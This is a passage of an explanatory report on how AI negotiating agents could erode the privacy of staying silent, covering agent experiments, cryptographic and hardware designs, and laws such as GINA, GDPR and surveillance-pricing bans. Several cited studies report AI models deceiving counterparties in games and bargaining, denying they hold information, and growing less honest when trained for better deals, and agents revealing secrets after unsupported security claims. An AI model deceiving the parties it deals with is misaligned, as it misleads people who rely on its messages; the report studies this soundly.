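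The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew, without saying which. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. The theory predicts that deception will fall when agents have less deniability.

But the reason may be simpler than an inference from silence. The transcripts suggest that the uninformed agents pressed one another to say who knew, so the informed agent faced a direct question. The information was also about a room, not the agent's own quality, and the agent could lie about it.

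Informed agents lied in 42 of these games, 28 of them with Grok 4.6, and in 39 they denied having the information. An agent that can't forge a driving record could likewise say that its user has no record to show. The receiver usually can't disprove this, and in Dye's model this doubt keeps silence safe. So at least some current models will exploit deniability where it exists. Claude Fable 5's deception rate also stayed high, which makes it hard to predict agents' behavior from capability alone.

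### Receivers that believe too much and act too little

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used bargaining experiments to test how far agents trust the messages they receive. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and made offers. In some versions, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. The same model played both roles, and the models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

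A judge model rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.11 (Opus 4.7) and about 1.36 for honesty, more often because they misled or withheld information than because they lied outright. The uninformed agents generally scored 2 or more for credulity. An agent that gives unprovable claims the benefit of the doubt may well do the same for silence, though the study didn't measure this.

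When only one agent knew the other's limit, the uninformed agent got the better price. This was partly because it opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. The informed agent then conceded more than it needed to, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible. An insurer's agent might likewise work out that a silent driver is a bad risk and still quote an ordinary premium.

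Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found such a gap in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*). They trained simple statistical readouts to recover information about a model's opponent from the model's internal activations. In repeated two-choice games, the best response to this information would have earned the model more than its actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's actual play was only 34% of the way from random to ideal choices.

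Jin, Luca and Martin found nearly the reverse in people, who misjudged silent senders but acted in line with their beliefs. For people, better information about silent senders should be enough to correct the price, but an agent might need a separate correction to make it use what it has already worked out.

The same models also struggled to combine inferences. The larger ones identified which of two types they faced more than 75% of the time when this took one step of reasoning, but less than 65% when it took two. With three steps, accuracy sometimes approached the 50% expected from guessing. The tasks differed in other ways, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. Still, the fifth worker in the Berlin game needed five steps to see that disclosure was in their interest. The models had to answer these games with only a single letter, and an agent that writes out its reasoning first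 might manage more steps.

A company may not need its agent to reason through the chain. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow a mathematical rule for updating beliefs when the prompt described it. An insurer could therefore use past claims to calculate how much riskier silent drivers are, and write the surcharge into its agent's instructions. A receiver's failure to penalize silence looks like the easiest weakness in these experiments to fix, and the receiver has a financial reason to fix it.

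### Would training on deals teach the inference?

Developers could also train agents by rewarding them for good deals. This could plausibly move the agents toward full unraveling even if they never reasoned about it.

No agent has to think five steps ahead, because training works through the steps one at a time. In thousands of practice rounds with the same five job applicants, the employer's agent at first pays silent applicants 3. The agents for applicants 4 and 5 sometimes try showing the certificate, earn more, and learn to repeat it. The employer's agent now overpays each remaining silent applicant by 1 on average, so training lowers its offer to 2. Applicant 3's agent then learns that disclosing earns more, and the process continues.

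No study has trained agents this way with verifiable records. The nearest evidence supports the hypothesis for senders but not for receivers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own gains from bargaining. It got much better prices in both roles, buyer and seller. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although nothing in the reward favored deception.

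The other half of the mechanism requires buyers to be warier, but training made them slightly more credulous. This happened even when the buyer and seller trained together, so a lack of clever opponents can't fully explain it. Joint training also led to fewer deals and lower total gains, which suggests that training may not reach the outcome that theory predicts. The study covered one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models may learn differently.

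Training agents with other rewards could slow unraveling. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models against a counterparty that tried to reconstruct users' private facts from each reply. The reward rose with task progress and fell with leakage. In models with 8 billion parameters, leakage dropped by 31 to 44 percentage points, and task performance improved too.

However, the researchers built their examples so that the private facts were unnecessary for the task and could help the other side. The models therefore learned to withhold such facts, but not when to disclose favorable ones. A safe driver's agent trained this way might withhold a clean record and lose its user a discount. If many agents did this, silence would be less damaging for everyone else, because the silent group would include good drivers. A developer who rewarded agents for getting lower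 premiums would train this habit away.

Stronger reasoning might have a similar effect to training on deals. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies comparing language models with people, includes a 2024 experiment on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The better the agents reasoned, the closer their play came to the theoretical solution and the further it moved from that of real people. But in The Chameleon, GPT-5 was the best guesser and one of the worst at keeping the secret. If receivers improve faster than senders, silence would become more harmful to users before their agents learned to anticipate that harm.

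Insurers and lenders could also train their agents on how silent customers turned out, but landlords have no such data on the silent applicants they reject.

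## Technical designs that could keep silence safe

Most privacy technology keeps data away from people who should not have it. Unraveling also harms people who never hand over any data, such as the least valuable of the five job applicants. To keep silence safe, a design has to change what the other side concludes from it. Encrypting a document the user felt forced to send doesn't change that conclusion.

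*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a negotiating agent that runs entirely on the user's hardware. The user's negotiating limits stay on the device, so no company server can leak them. But an insurer that receives no driving record from this agent can still infer that the record is bad, as it could with any other customer who withheld one.

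### Proving only part of a record

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A tenant could use one to prove that her income is above a threshold without showing the landlord a payslip. Partial proofs like this can lower prices for shoppers, as the price bands did. With records such as income, the effect depends on which thresholds people can prove they exceed.

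Suppose again that types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the receiver pays each sender their expected type. If the only provable statement is "my type is at least 0.5", everyone above 0.5 proves it. Their average type is 0.75, so each of them gets 0.75, while each silent sender gets 0.25. A sender of type 0.9 would like to stand out from one of type 0.6 but can't, so the unraveling stops at 0.5.

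| Lines that senders can prove | Resulting groups | Pay in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone together | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Four | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 |
| Any line | Each type alone | The sender's exact type |

The last row works like Grossman's box of apples, because the receiver takes "at least 0.6" to mean exactly 0.6. The cryptography works perfectly and the landlord never sees a payslip, but still learns what the tenant earns. In the second row, the limit on what people could prove protected them.

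The position of the line determines how the loss is spread among senders. With a line at *t*, silent senders get *t*/2 instead of 0.5. A line at 0.1 leaves a tenth of senders silent, and each loses 0.45. A line at 0.9 leaves nine tenths silent, and each loses 0.05. The total loss is the same in both cases, but the lower line concentrates it on fewer people.

A fixed line also protects users only if they have no other proof to offer. A tenant of type 0.9 who still has her payslip will attach it to the credential, and the group above the line will then unravel as before. If the system lets receivers choose the line, they can ask more than once. An insurer's agent could ask whether a driver is above 0.5, then above 0.75 or 0.25, and so on. Seven questions narrow the driver's type to 1/128 of the range, and the insurer can count a refusal as a no.

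Receivers have a legitimate reason to want more than one fact. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. The buyer expects a forklift and receives an elephant. The proof was true, but the buyer hadn't thought to ask whether the product needed 40 gallons of water a day. A landlord who sees only that a tenant's income is above a threshold may have similar worries, and each further question is another that the tenant could look bad for not answering.

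### Government identity wallets

Governments are starting to build the systems that could issue such proofs. Every European Union member state had to offer a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

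The wallet is a phone app that will hold digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licenses, disability certificates and education records. State registers will confirm that the holder has the rights the documents give. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups doubt the safeguards are ready and warn that the system could make Europeans easier to track.

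Tracking is a danger even for people who are happy to show a document. For people who would rather not, the risk depends mainly on which statements the wallet lets holders prove, and whether a landlord or employer can add to the list. A wallet that could prove only "over 18" would create one dividing line, while one that could prove any grade average or any number of years since a driving offense would come close to the last row of the table.

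Ozols said the wallet will be optional, but this offers little protection, since the unraveling argument already assumes voluntary disclosure. The wallet may also weaken deniability, because employers will be less likely to believe an applicant has lost a diploma once most people can show a state-backed copy in seconds.

### Disclosure to matching devices

A person may be willing to prove a fact but hold back because the proof would expose them to some other harm. DiGiovanni and Clifton study this problem using the example of a war that inspectors could have prevented. One country proposes to another how to divide disputed territory, without knowing whether the second country's army is weak or strong. The second country also has a weak point, equally likely to be in either of two places.

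Suppose the first country would gain 1 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 2 from an attack on the wrong one. If it has to guess with even odds, it expects to lose 0.5, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors would learn the right place, so a strong opponent keeps them out. If the first country thinks its opponent is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes an offer suited to a weak one, and a strong opponent fights.

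DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a conditional disclosure device, which each side chooses before the bargaining. The device examines the other side's device before revealing anything. If the two match, both sides disclose everything and carry out an agreed plan, such as dividing the territory according to the army's true strength, with no sneak attack. If they don't match, the device discloses nothing and follows a plan to punish the other side. A country planning a sneak attack would need a different device, so it would never learn where the weak point was.

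The paper's main result is a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Here, an outcome can be stable if it is achievable and leaves each party at least as well off as under the worst punishment the others could impose while keeping their own secrets from it. The parties can therefore reach efficient deals that private information would otherwise block, including agreements to divide territory peacefully.

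Devices that recognize only exact copies of themselves would fail if two developers wrote different code for the same policy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that checks what the other program would do. Two such programs could wait for each other forever, so each one occasionally cooperates without checking. A cheater can exploit this, but if the programs skip the check 1% of the time, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

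The scheme requires more transparency than any current AI system or human institution has. Each agent must be able to read the other's code and confirm that this code controls the other's behavior. It must also show its own code without exposing the private facts stored alongside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the scheme as an ideal for research to aim at, and note that developers may need to coordinate before their agents can understand each other's commitments.

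Even if the design worked, it would not keep secrets from the other party. The first country learns where the weak point is, and the second is safe only because the first can no longer act on that information. Similarly, a tenant would reveal her full record to the landlord in return for binding terms. By design, a device that refused to disclose would trigger the punishment.

In principle, the parties could agree to binding terms that don't depend on the record. With such terms, a single employer and the five job applicants could settle on pay of 3 for everyone, with the employer refusing to hire anyone who broke the agreement. But the folk theorem permits many other outcomes, including some in which the employer uses every certificate in full.

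### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's code, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out a fact that another agent's device had withheld. Stephenson and colleagues develop a similar design for inventors, who have to explain an idea to sell it, even though an investor who has heard the explanation may no longer need to pay.

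The NDAI proposal, whose name plays on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), uses a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting outsiders see or change what happens inside. The inventor's agent explains the idea to the investor's agent there. If both accept a price, the system releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, the system deletes the conversation.

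Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. In an ordinary negotiation, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the 40. Inside the sealed environment, the agents can discuss the idea freely and split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing valuable secrets among several providers. Even then, if a secret is valuable enough, the providers would gain more by colluding to steal it than they would risk in penalties.

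A landlord choosing among forty applicants could use the same method. The landlord's agent would read all forty financial histories inside the sealed environment, choose one tenant, and delete the other histories. The 39 rejected applicants would benefit, because today a landlord may keep their documents for years. But an applicant whose agent submitted nothing would still lose the apartment, because the landlord's agent can draw the same inferences from silence inside the hardware as outside it.

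Sealing may even speed up unraveling, because it removes a good reason for staying silent. When people are less afraid that a landlord will misuse their documents, fewer of them stay silent.

The result that leaves the hardware can also reveal the private record. If an insurer's agent sets each premium exactly in line with risk, the insurer can infer the risk from the premium without seeing the file. A yes-or-no decision reveals much less. Sealed bargaining therefore hides more from a landlord who accepts or rejects tenants at a fixed rent than from an insurer who charges every driver a different price.

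Agents also have to recognize when they are in a secure environment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten models, each playing an inventor's agent answering an investor's question. Some agents' instructions stated that the environment was secure. Some could also request an attestation, a certificate from the hardware that the right program is running. Another model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything. The averages cover 2,000 replies.

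| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement said it was secure | 0.45 |
| A statement said so, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| A statement said so, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation, but their responses to a successful one differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, an unsupported claim of security raised disclosure far more than adding a successful attestation did. If agents are this easy to reassure, a false claim could lead them to reveal facts that the hardware was supposed to protect. However, the claim appeared in the agents' own instructions, and they might be more suspicious if it came from a counterparty.

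None of the agents ran inside protected hardware, and the attestations were simulated. Bottazzi and Park also describe an earlier trial in which AI players of the board game Diplomacy could negotiate under sealed conditions. They had expected more alliances, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary play.

### Adding noise to offers

Keeping the conversation sealed doesn't help if the counterparty can learn a secret from the offers themselves. In the health insurance example from *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking steps point to its limit of $3,000.

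Rani's remedy is to add a random amount to each offer, larger in the early rounds and smaller near the end, to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical standard that statisticians developed to protect individuals in databases. In bargaining, the standard requires that two customers with similar limits be about equally likely to produce any given pattern of offers. The chance of any set of offer sequences under one limit can be at most *e*^ε times its chance under the other, plus a small allowance δ. Leaving δ aside, the ratio is at most about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so the offers reveal very little, but it can reach 148 when ε is 5, and the offers can then reveal much more.

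Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits ranging from $2,000 to $8,000, and trained three kinds of statistical model to guess the limit from the offers. A guess counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the true limit, which is 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle would be right about 10% of the time.

| | Ordinary offers | Randomized offers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 82% to 83% | 33% to 40% |
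| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the limit | 89.0% | 90.8% |

Accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. A model that adapted to the randomized offers did only slightly better than one that did not (34.1% versus 32.5%). Negotiations took about 43% longer.

Rani counts the increase in the last row as a gain, but for a buyer it is a loss, because the price moves closer to the most they would pay. With a limit of $3,000, the average price would rise by $54, so the experiment doesn't show that a buyer would save money by hiding the limit this way. The observer in the simulations also never used its guess to set a price, so the figures don't include the benefit of facing a seller who knows less.

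The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. By Rani's formula, the tested version has an ε above 28, which allows a ratio of more than a trillion. Rani acknowledges that ε can be large and relies on the measured fall in accuracy as evidence of practical protection. The guarantee also assumes a public ceiling on offers, but the simulated agents stopped at their private limit, so their highest offers could reveal it. The observer in the simulation only watched, whereas a real insurer could make offers designed to test how the agent responds.

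This design protects bargaining limits, to which the unraveling argument doesn't apply. It prevents leakage but doesn't make it safer to withhold a driving record. Noise in the offers also doesn't hide a student's tight budget when the agent compares cheap headphones throughout the conversation. To address such leaks, Alavi and Nozari propose changing how users delegate, for example by using an intermediary to make shoppers anonymous or by rotating their profiles. They accept that this would make the agent's help less personal.

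### When a provider keeps silent for everyone

A certified driving record has to be true, so an agent can't blur it as it blurs an offer. Its provider could instead randomize whether the agent sends the record. Suppose a provider that served the whole market withheld the records of a random tenth of its users. To an insurer, those users would look like people without evidence. In the earlier deniability model, the bottom 24% of the remaining users could then stay silent too, and every silent user would get 0.24. But the random tenth would have averaged 0.5 by disclosing, so protecting other people's privacy would leave them worse off on average.

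A provider could go further and never send anyone's record. If all the users stayed, receivers could conclude nothing from silence and would pay everyone 0.5. Unlike sealed hardware or randomized offers, this would remove the penalty for silence. But the best users would have a reason to leave. Someone of type 0.9 gets 0.5 by staying and could get 0.9 by leaving and showing the record, which would start the usual unraveling.

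The provider could keep some of these users by offering a service they don't want to lose. Losing it would work like the cost of disclosure in the earlier model. A service worth 0.1 would keep only the bottom 20% of users, and the provider would need one worth 0.5 to keep everyone. That is as much as the average user earns in the model, so convenience alone is unlikely to be enough.

With side payments, a pool could keep even its most valuable members. Suppose five job applicants are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to an employer, which pays each of them 3. The provider collects 2 from applicant 1 and 1 from applicant 2, then gives 1 to applicant 4 and 2 to applicant 5. Everyone ends up with their own worth, so nobody would earn more by leaving, and the employer never learns which applicant is worth what. Anyone who values privacy even slightly would prefer to stay. However, the provider has to know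 every applicant's worth, and the least valuable applicants get privacy but not the extra pay they would get in an ordinary pool.

People might also join before they know their type, as a new driver might to insure against turning out to be a bad risk. But a driver who then goes five years without an accident will want to leave, so the arrangement would need a way to prevent that.

A rival provider could make leaving easier without revealing anyone's exact record. It might accept only users with records above 0.5 and disclose nothing more about them. Its users would get 0.75 each, and those left with the first provider would get 0.25. A user's choice of provider would reveal as much as a credential showing only whether their record is above 0.5.

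### Mediators and the way around them

*Mediated Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows what an intermediary could achieve if nobody could bypass it. The mediator first commits publicly to a rule for turning evidence into a signal, such as a recommendation to accept a tenant. Senders then submit their evidence to the mediator, and the receiver sees only the signal.

Suppose 30 of 100 tenants are reliable, and a landlord with plenty of apartments accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be reliable. With direct disclosure, the 30 prove they are reliable and the landlord rejects everyone else. A mediator that sees all the records could instead recommend the 30 reliable tenants plus 30 of the others, chosen at random. The landlord knows that half of the recommended tenants are reliable, so the landlord accepts all 60. Twice as many people get an apartment, and the landlord can't tell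 which of them had poor records.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every type can prove exactly who they are, and all types want the same things from the receiver, a mediator can bring about any outcome the receiver would be willing to go along with. Although complete proof causes unraveling when people deal with the receiver directly, here it lets the mediator check everyone's type and then decide how much to pass on.

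The mediator still penalizes silence. To make everyone submit their records, it gives anyone who withholds evidence the worst result its rule allows. In the example, a tenant who showed the mediator nothing would get no recommendation. Tenants would have to show the mediator their records to keep them private from the landlord, and the landlord would still know that the 40 tenants without a recommendation were unreliable.

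Senders in the model also have no way to show evidence directly to the receiver. The reliable tenants wouldn't need one, since the landlord already accepts them all. But the landlord would be better off seeing the certificates, and might refuse to consider anyone who applied through the mediator. Where pay rises with every improvement in type, the best senders would also want to go around the mediator. An issuer could prevent this by releasing records only to the mediator, but people would then lose the control over their own data that, as Peppet argued, helps make unraveling possible.

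Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, study when a group of people will stay silent even though some of them could leave the group together. A silent group fails their test if some of its members could announce that they are leaving and all gain once the receiver understands who has left. The leavers must back up the announcement with evidence that nobody else who would want to join them can produce.

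One of their examples is a politician in office who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit a voter better. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If the incumbent says nothing, either challenger is worth only 0.5 on average, so the voter keeps the incumbent. If the incumbent reveals the truth, the incumbent loses either way. A voter could still make the incumbent reveal it by treating silence as a sign that, for example, the left-wing challenger is better. Gieczewski and Titova reject this reading because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases, so silence passes their test.

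In the other example, a sender has high or low quality and also a second trait, A or B. The sender gains if the receiver believes the quality is high, but loses if the receiver learns anything about the second trait. If everyone stays silent, each sender gets a payoff of about 0.71. High-quality senders can raise their payoff to 1 by proving their quality without revealing the second trait, which leaves low-quality senders with 0. The receiver therefore learns each sender's quality, but the second trait stays private.

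By this test, a provider's pool of job certificates would fail if users could still show their own certificates, because applicant 5 could leave the pool without the others, then applicant 4, and so on. A person's religion or home town is more like the second trait, as long as receivers don't agree on which answers are good. A provider that withheld those facts for all its users could expect the silence to last. If it withheld clean driving records, it would lose its safest drivers to any rival willing to disclose those records.

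## Legal rules: don't ask, don't tell, don't use

A law can bind every provider, so users with good records couldn't avoid it by switching providers. Peppet sorted possible laws by what they forbid. A don't-ask rule bars the receiver from requesting a fact, a don't-tell rule bars the sender from volunteering it, and a don't-use rule bars the receiver from basing a decision on it.

The example of the five job applicants shows how much the choice of rule matters. The applicants are worth 1 to 5, and each would earn 3 if everyone stayed silent.

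| Rule | What applicant 5 gains by being first to show the certificate | What applicant 1 ends up earning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 1 |
| Don't tell | 2, but only by breaking the law | 3 |
| Don't use | Nothing | 3 |

### Employers who may not ask

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask job applicants whether they have a disability before making an offer. Other US rules forbid questions about marital status, and some states forbid questions about religion or politics. These rules do little against unraveling, because it starts when people with good news share it without being asked. Peppet quotes Robert Frank, who concluded that a law against asking women about marriage and children would also have to stop applicants from volunteering the answers.

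The ADA also forbids employers to discriminate against qualified people with disabilities. Suppose an applicant's agent attaches a clean medical report to every application. The employer hasn't asked an illegal question. But if it suspected that another applicant, who sent no report, had a disability and rejected them for that reason, it would be breaking the law, although the applicant would struggle to prove it.

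Salary-history bans often have a gap in this second layer. California's law stops employers from seeking an applicant's past pay "personally or through an agent", and generally from relying on it. But if an applicant reveals it voluntarily and "without prompting", the employer may use it to set the salary. This gap matters because more American workers said they would volunteer their pay in 2021 than in 2019.

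Legislators presumably had human recruiters in mind when they wrote "agent", but an employer's AI agent that requests a payslip should fall under the same ban. What counts as prompting is less clear when two programs communicate. An employer's system might include an optional field for current salary, or reply faster to applications that contain a payslip. Applicants' agents could learn from the replies to attach payslips without being asked. Unless regulators treated such fields and reply patterns as questions, employers could easily avoid the ban.

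### People who may not tell

Don't-tell rules are rarer. Peppet's main example is the ban on banks and examiners publicly discussing examination results. If healthy banks could publish their results, depositors would move their money to those banks. Weaker banks that might have survived with help would then collapse.

Peppet doubts that this approach could work for personal information. Banks are accustomed to close regulation, and a bank run does enormous damage. Individuals in the United States have a constitutional right to free speech, and Peppet thinks it would be "bizarre and unconstitutional" to forbid people to disclose facts about themselves on a resume. Disclosure can also be useful, for instance by helping employers put people in suitable jobs.

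A legislature might regulate agents instead of people, for example by forbidding providers to send health records to insurers by default. Users could still send the records themselves, so the rule would restore some of the effort that agents remove. It might still face a constitutional challenge. In September 2026, a federal judge in New York provisionally blocked part of a state law restricting the use of software that recommends rents to landlords (Devlin 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them, and called the decision a "close call". A message that an agent sends in its user's name seems at least as much like speech as a recommended rent.

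People can also get around a don't-tell rule by sending a different signal. Peppet describes American colleges that promise to ignore applicants' financial need and refuse applications that mention it. Students who need aid tend to avoid early admission, because it commits them to one college before they can compare offers. A college can therefore admit fewer needy students by taking more of its class early.

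Insurance customers can send a similar signal through the policy they choose. In the earlier example, people could lose $10,000, half with a 1% chance and half with a 9% chance. Accepting a $2,000 deductible costs a low-risk person $20 a year on average and a high-risk person $180. If the insurer takes $100 off the premium for accepting it, low-risk people gain $80 and high-risk people would lose $80. An agent that only compares expected costs will choose the deductible for low-risk users, which reveals their risk even if the agent discloses nothing about their health.

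Peppet also mentions "don't know" rules, which put the information out of everyone's reach. Two scholars proposed that presidents keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open during their lifetimes. A president's refusal to produce the diary in a scandal would then prove nothing. Similarly, if an agent could not release its user's medical record to insurers, the user would regain deniability. The restriction would have to apply to everyone, though, because an insurer could draw conclusions about people who chose it.

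### Decisions that may not use the fact

Peppet considers don't-use rules the best hope of stopping unraveling. If an insurer must charge the same premium whatever a test shows, healthy customers have no financial reason to send their results, and customers who withhold theirs don't pay more.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) is the leading US example. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility, and bars employers from using it in decisions such as hiring. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. An agent would therefore achieve nothing by sending a favorable genetic test result to a health insurer, but sending it to a life insurer might get its user a cheaper policy where state law allows.

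A use ban has to cover every decision that matters. If the employer in the five-applicant example had to pay everyone 3 but could hire whomever it liked, it would use the certificates to choose applicants 4 and 5. The ban also has to cover inferences from silence. American criminal law has an explicit rule for this. If a defendant who doesn't testify asks for the instruction, the judge must tell the jury not to hold that silence against the defendant.

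Other facts can serve as proxies for the one the law protects. Suppose a genetic test would separate the two groups in the insurance example, whose expected losses are $100 and $900, but the law bans its use. Insurers can still legally ask about a habit that 80% of low-risk people and 20% of high-risk people have. People with the habit cost $260 on average and those without it cost $740, so asking about it restores 60% of the price difference that the ban was meant to remove. Low-risk people without the habit pay $740 and can't use the test to show that they are low-risk.

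Agents could supply many such facts at once. With three such habits, independent of one another within each risk group, someone who had all three would have an expected loss of about $112, almost what the test itself would have shown. A law can prevent this by listing the facts that insurers may use and banning all others. The Affordable Care Act did so for individual health insurance in the United States, where premiums may vary only with age, location, family size and tobacco use. Posner's nonsmoker can still get a lower premium there, but few other kinds of good health news can reduce it.

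Peppet notes that many people doubt regulators can keep insurers from using genetic information. Software might make enforcement easier, because a regulator could send an insurer's agent the same application with the protected fact, without it, and with an unfavorable version of it, then compare the prices. Compliance may be harder, since telling an agent to ignore a fact can backfire, as it did in one of the shopping experiments. An insurer would be safer removing a volunteered test result before its agent could read it.

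The main objection to use bans is that they make low-risk people subsidize high-risk ones. At a common premium of $500, each low-risk person in the example pays $400 more than their risk costs. Use bans can also weaken incentives. Peppet quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that when it is harder to tell people apart, it becomes a little easier to default on loans or shirk at work. Similarly, a ban on using data from car monitors would weaken drivers' incentive to drive safely.

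A use ban is also paternalistic, as Peppet acknowledges, because it overrides two parties who both want to use the information. This paternalism is easier to justify for traits people can't change than for habits such as speeding.

### Whether a discount makes consent unfree

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't fit neatly into these three categories, allows organizations to process personal data only on certain legal grounds. One is consent, which must be specific, informed and freely given. When judging whether consent was freely given, authorities must take "utmost account" of whether a company demanded consent to processing that its service didn't require. Under the regulation's preamble, consent isn't freely given if a person can't refuse it "without detriment".

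Consent can still be freely given when a company offers a discount for it. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2020, some incentives are lawful, but the company has to show that people still had a free choice. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that users who refuse unnecessary data processing by Facebook must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The authorities added in 2024 that large platforms will usually fail to give users a free choice if the only options are consenting and paying.

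Unraveling makes this test hard to apply. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost €400 a year and the other half €600, and everyone pays €500. The insurer then offers a premium of €400 to customers whose driving data show that they are safe. In the first year, those who refuse still pay €500, so the offer looks like a harmless discount. Once all the safe drivers accept, the insurer has to charge the rest €600. Drivers who refuse now pay €100 more than before the scheme, although the consent form hasn't changed. The GDPR's test examines the choice one company gives one person, but the harm here comes from other customers' choices.

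An insurer or landlord may not have to rely on consent, because it can argue that it needs the data to prepare a contract the applicant has requested. The rule that consent must be freely given then doesn't apply. Health data have stricter protection and often require explicit consent. If consent is required, a user who has told an agent to share whatever gets the best price has hardly given specific consent to each disclosure.

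The GDPR's limits on automated decisions may do more for people who stay silent. They restrict decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The law allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for human review. If an insurer's AI agent marked an applicant down for silence, the applicant could use this right, although a human underwriter might draw the same conclusion.

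California forbids companies from discriminating against consumers for exercising their privacy rights. Pasquale and Carter suggest extending this idea so that a company could not cut off existing customers who refuse new data terms. But California allows a price difference that is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data, so companies can still offer the reward for disclosure that drives unraveling.

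### Bans on surveillance pricing

Several US states and cities have recently adopted a kind of don't-use rule for shopping. These rules restrict "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product. There is limited public evidence of how widely companies do this (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

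| Place | Status in late 2026 | What the law or bill restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since October 1 | Higher personalized prices at large food stores and delivery services |
| Connecticut | Signed in June, takes effect February 1, 2027 | Surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services |
| New Jersey | Signed in July, takes effect August 1, 2027 | Personalized grocery prices |
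| New York State | Passed in June, still unsigned in mid-November | Algorithms that use personal data to vary prices |
| Seattle | Signed in October | Surveillance pricing |
| New York City | Passed by the council on November 12 | Surveillance pricing by retailers and other businesses |

Enforcement differs too. Only the attorney general can enforce the Maryland and Connecticut laws, while New Jersey also lets private parties sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three*. New York City's bill would impose fines of up to $1,000 per violation. A 2025 New York State law already requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This notice informs shoppers but does little to change sellers' incentives.

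Most of these measures still let companies reward disclosure. InfoLawGroup's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* points out that Maryland's law applies only when a company uses personal data to raise a price. A store that wants to charge $10 to shoppers who share their data and $12 to everyone else can set the ordinary price at $12 and offer a $2 discount for sharing. A critic quoted by Salon (2026) said that a company could truthfully claim to use data only to lower prices while many people pay more.

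Maryland also exempts loyalty programs, promotional offers and, according to Mondaq's *Maryland Legislature Passes Personalized Pricing Ban With Narrow Scope*, pricing based on consent. A shopping agent that routinely accepted a store's terms might therefore give up its user's protection. Connecticut's exemption for loyalty programs seems narrower. InfoLawGroup says the law can apply when a retailer uses data to give some members better offers than others.

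Some of these exemptions make sense, because a student card can get a shopper a lower price without raising anyone else's, and a ban on all personalized prices would end such discounts. New York City's bill exempts loyalty programs and genuine discounts for students and veterans. It is hard to keep these discounts while preventing stores from using their ordinary price to penalize shoppers who don't disclose personal information.

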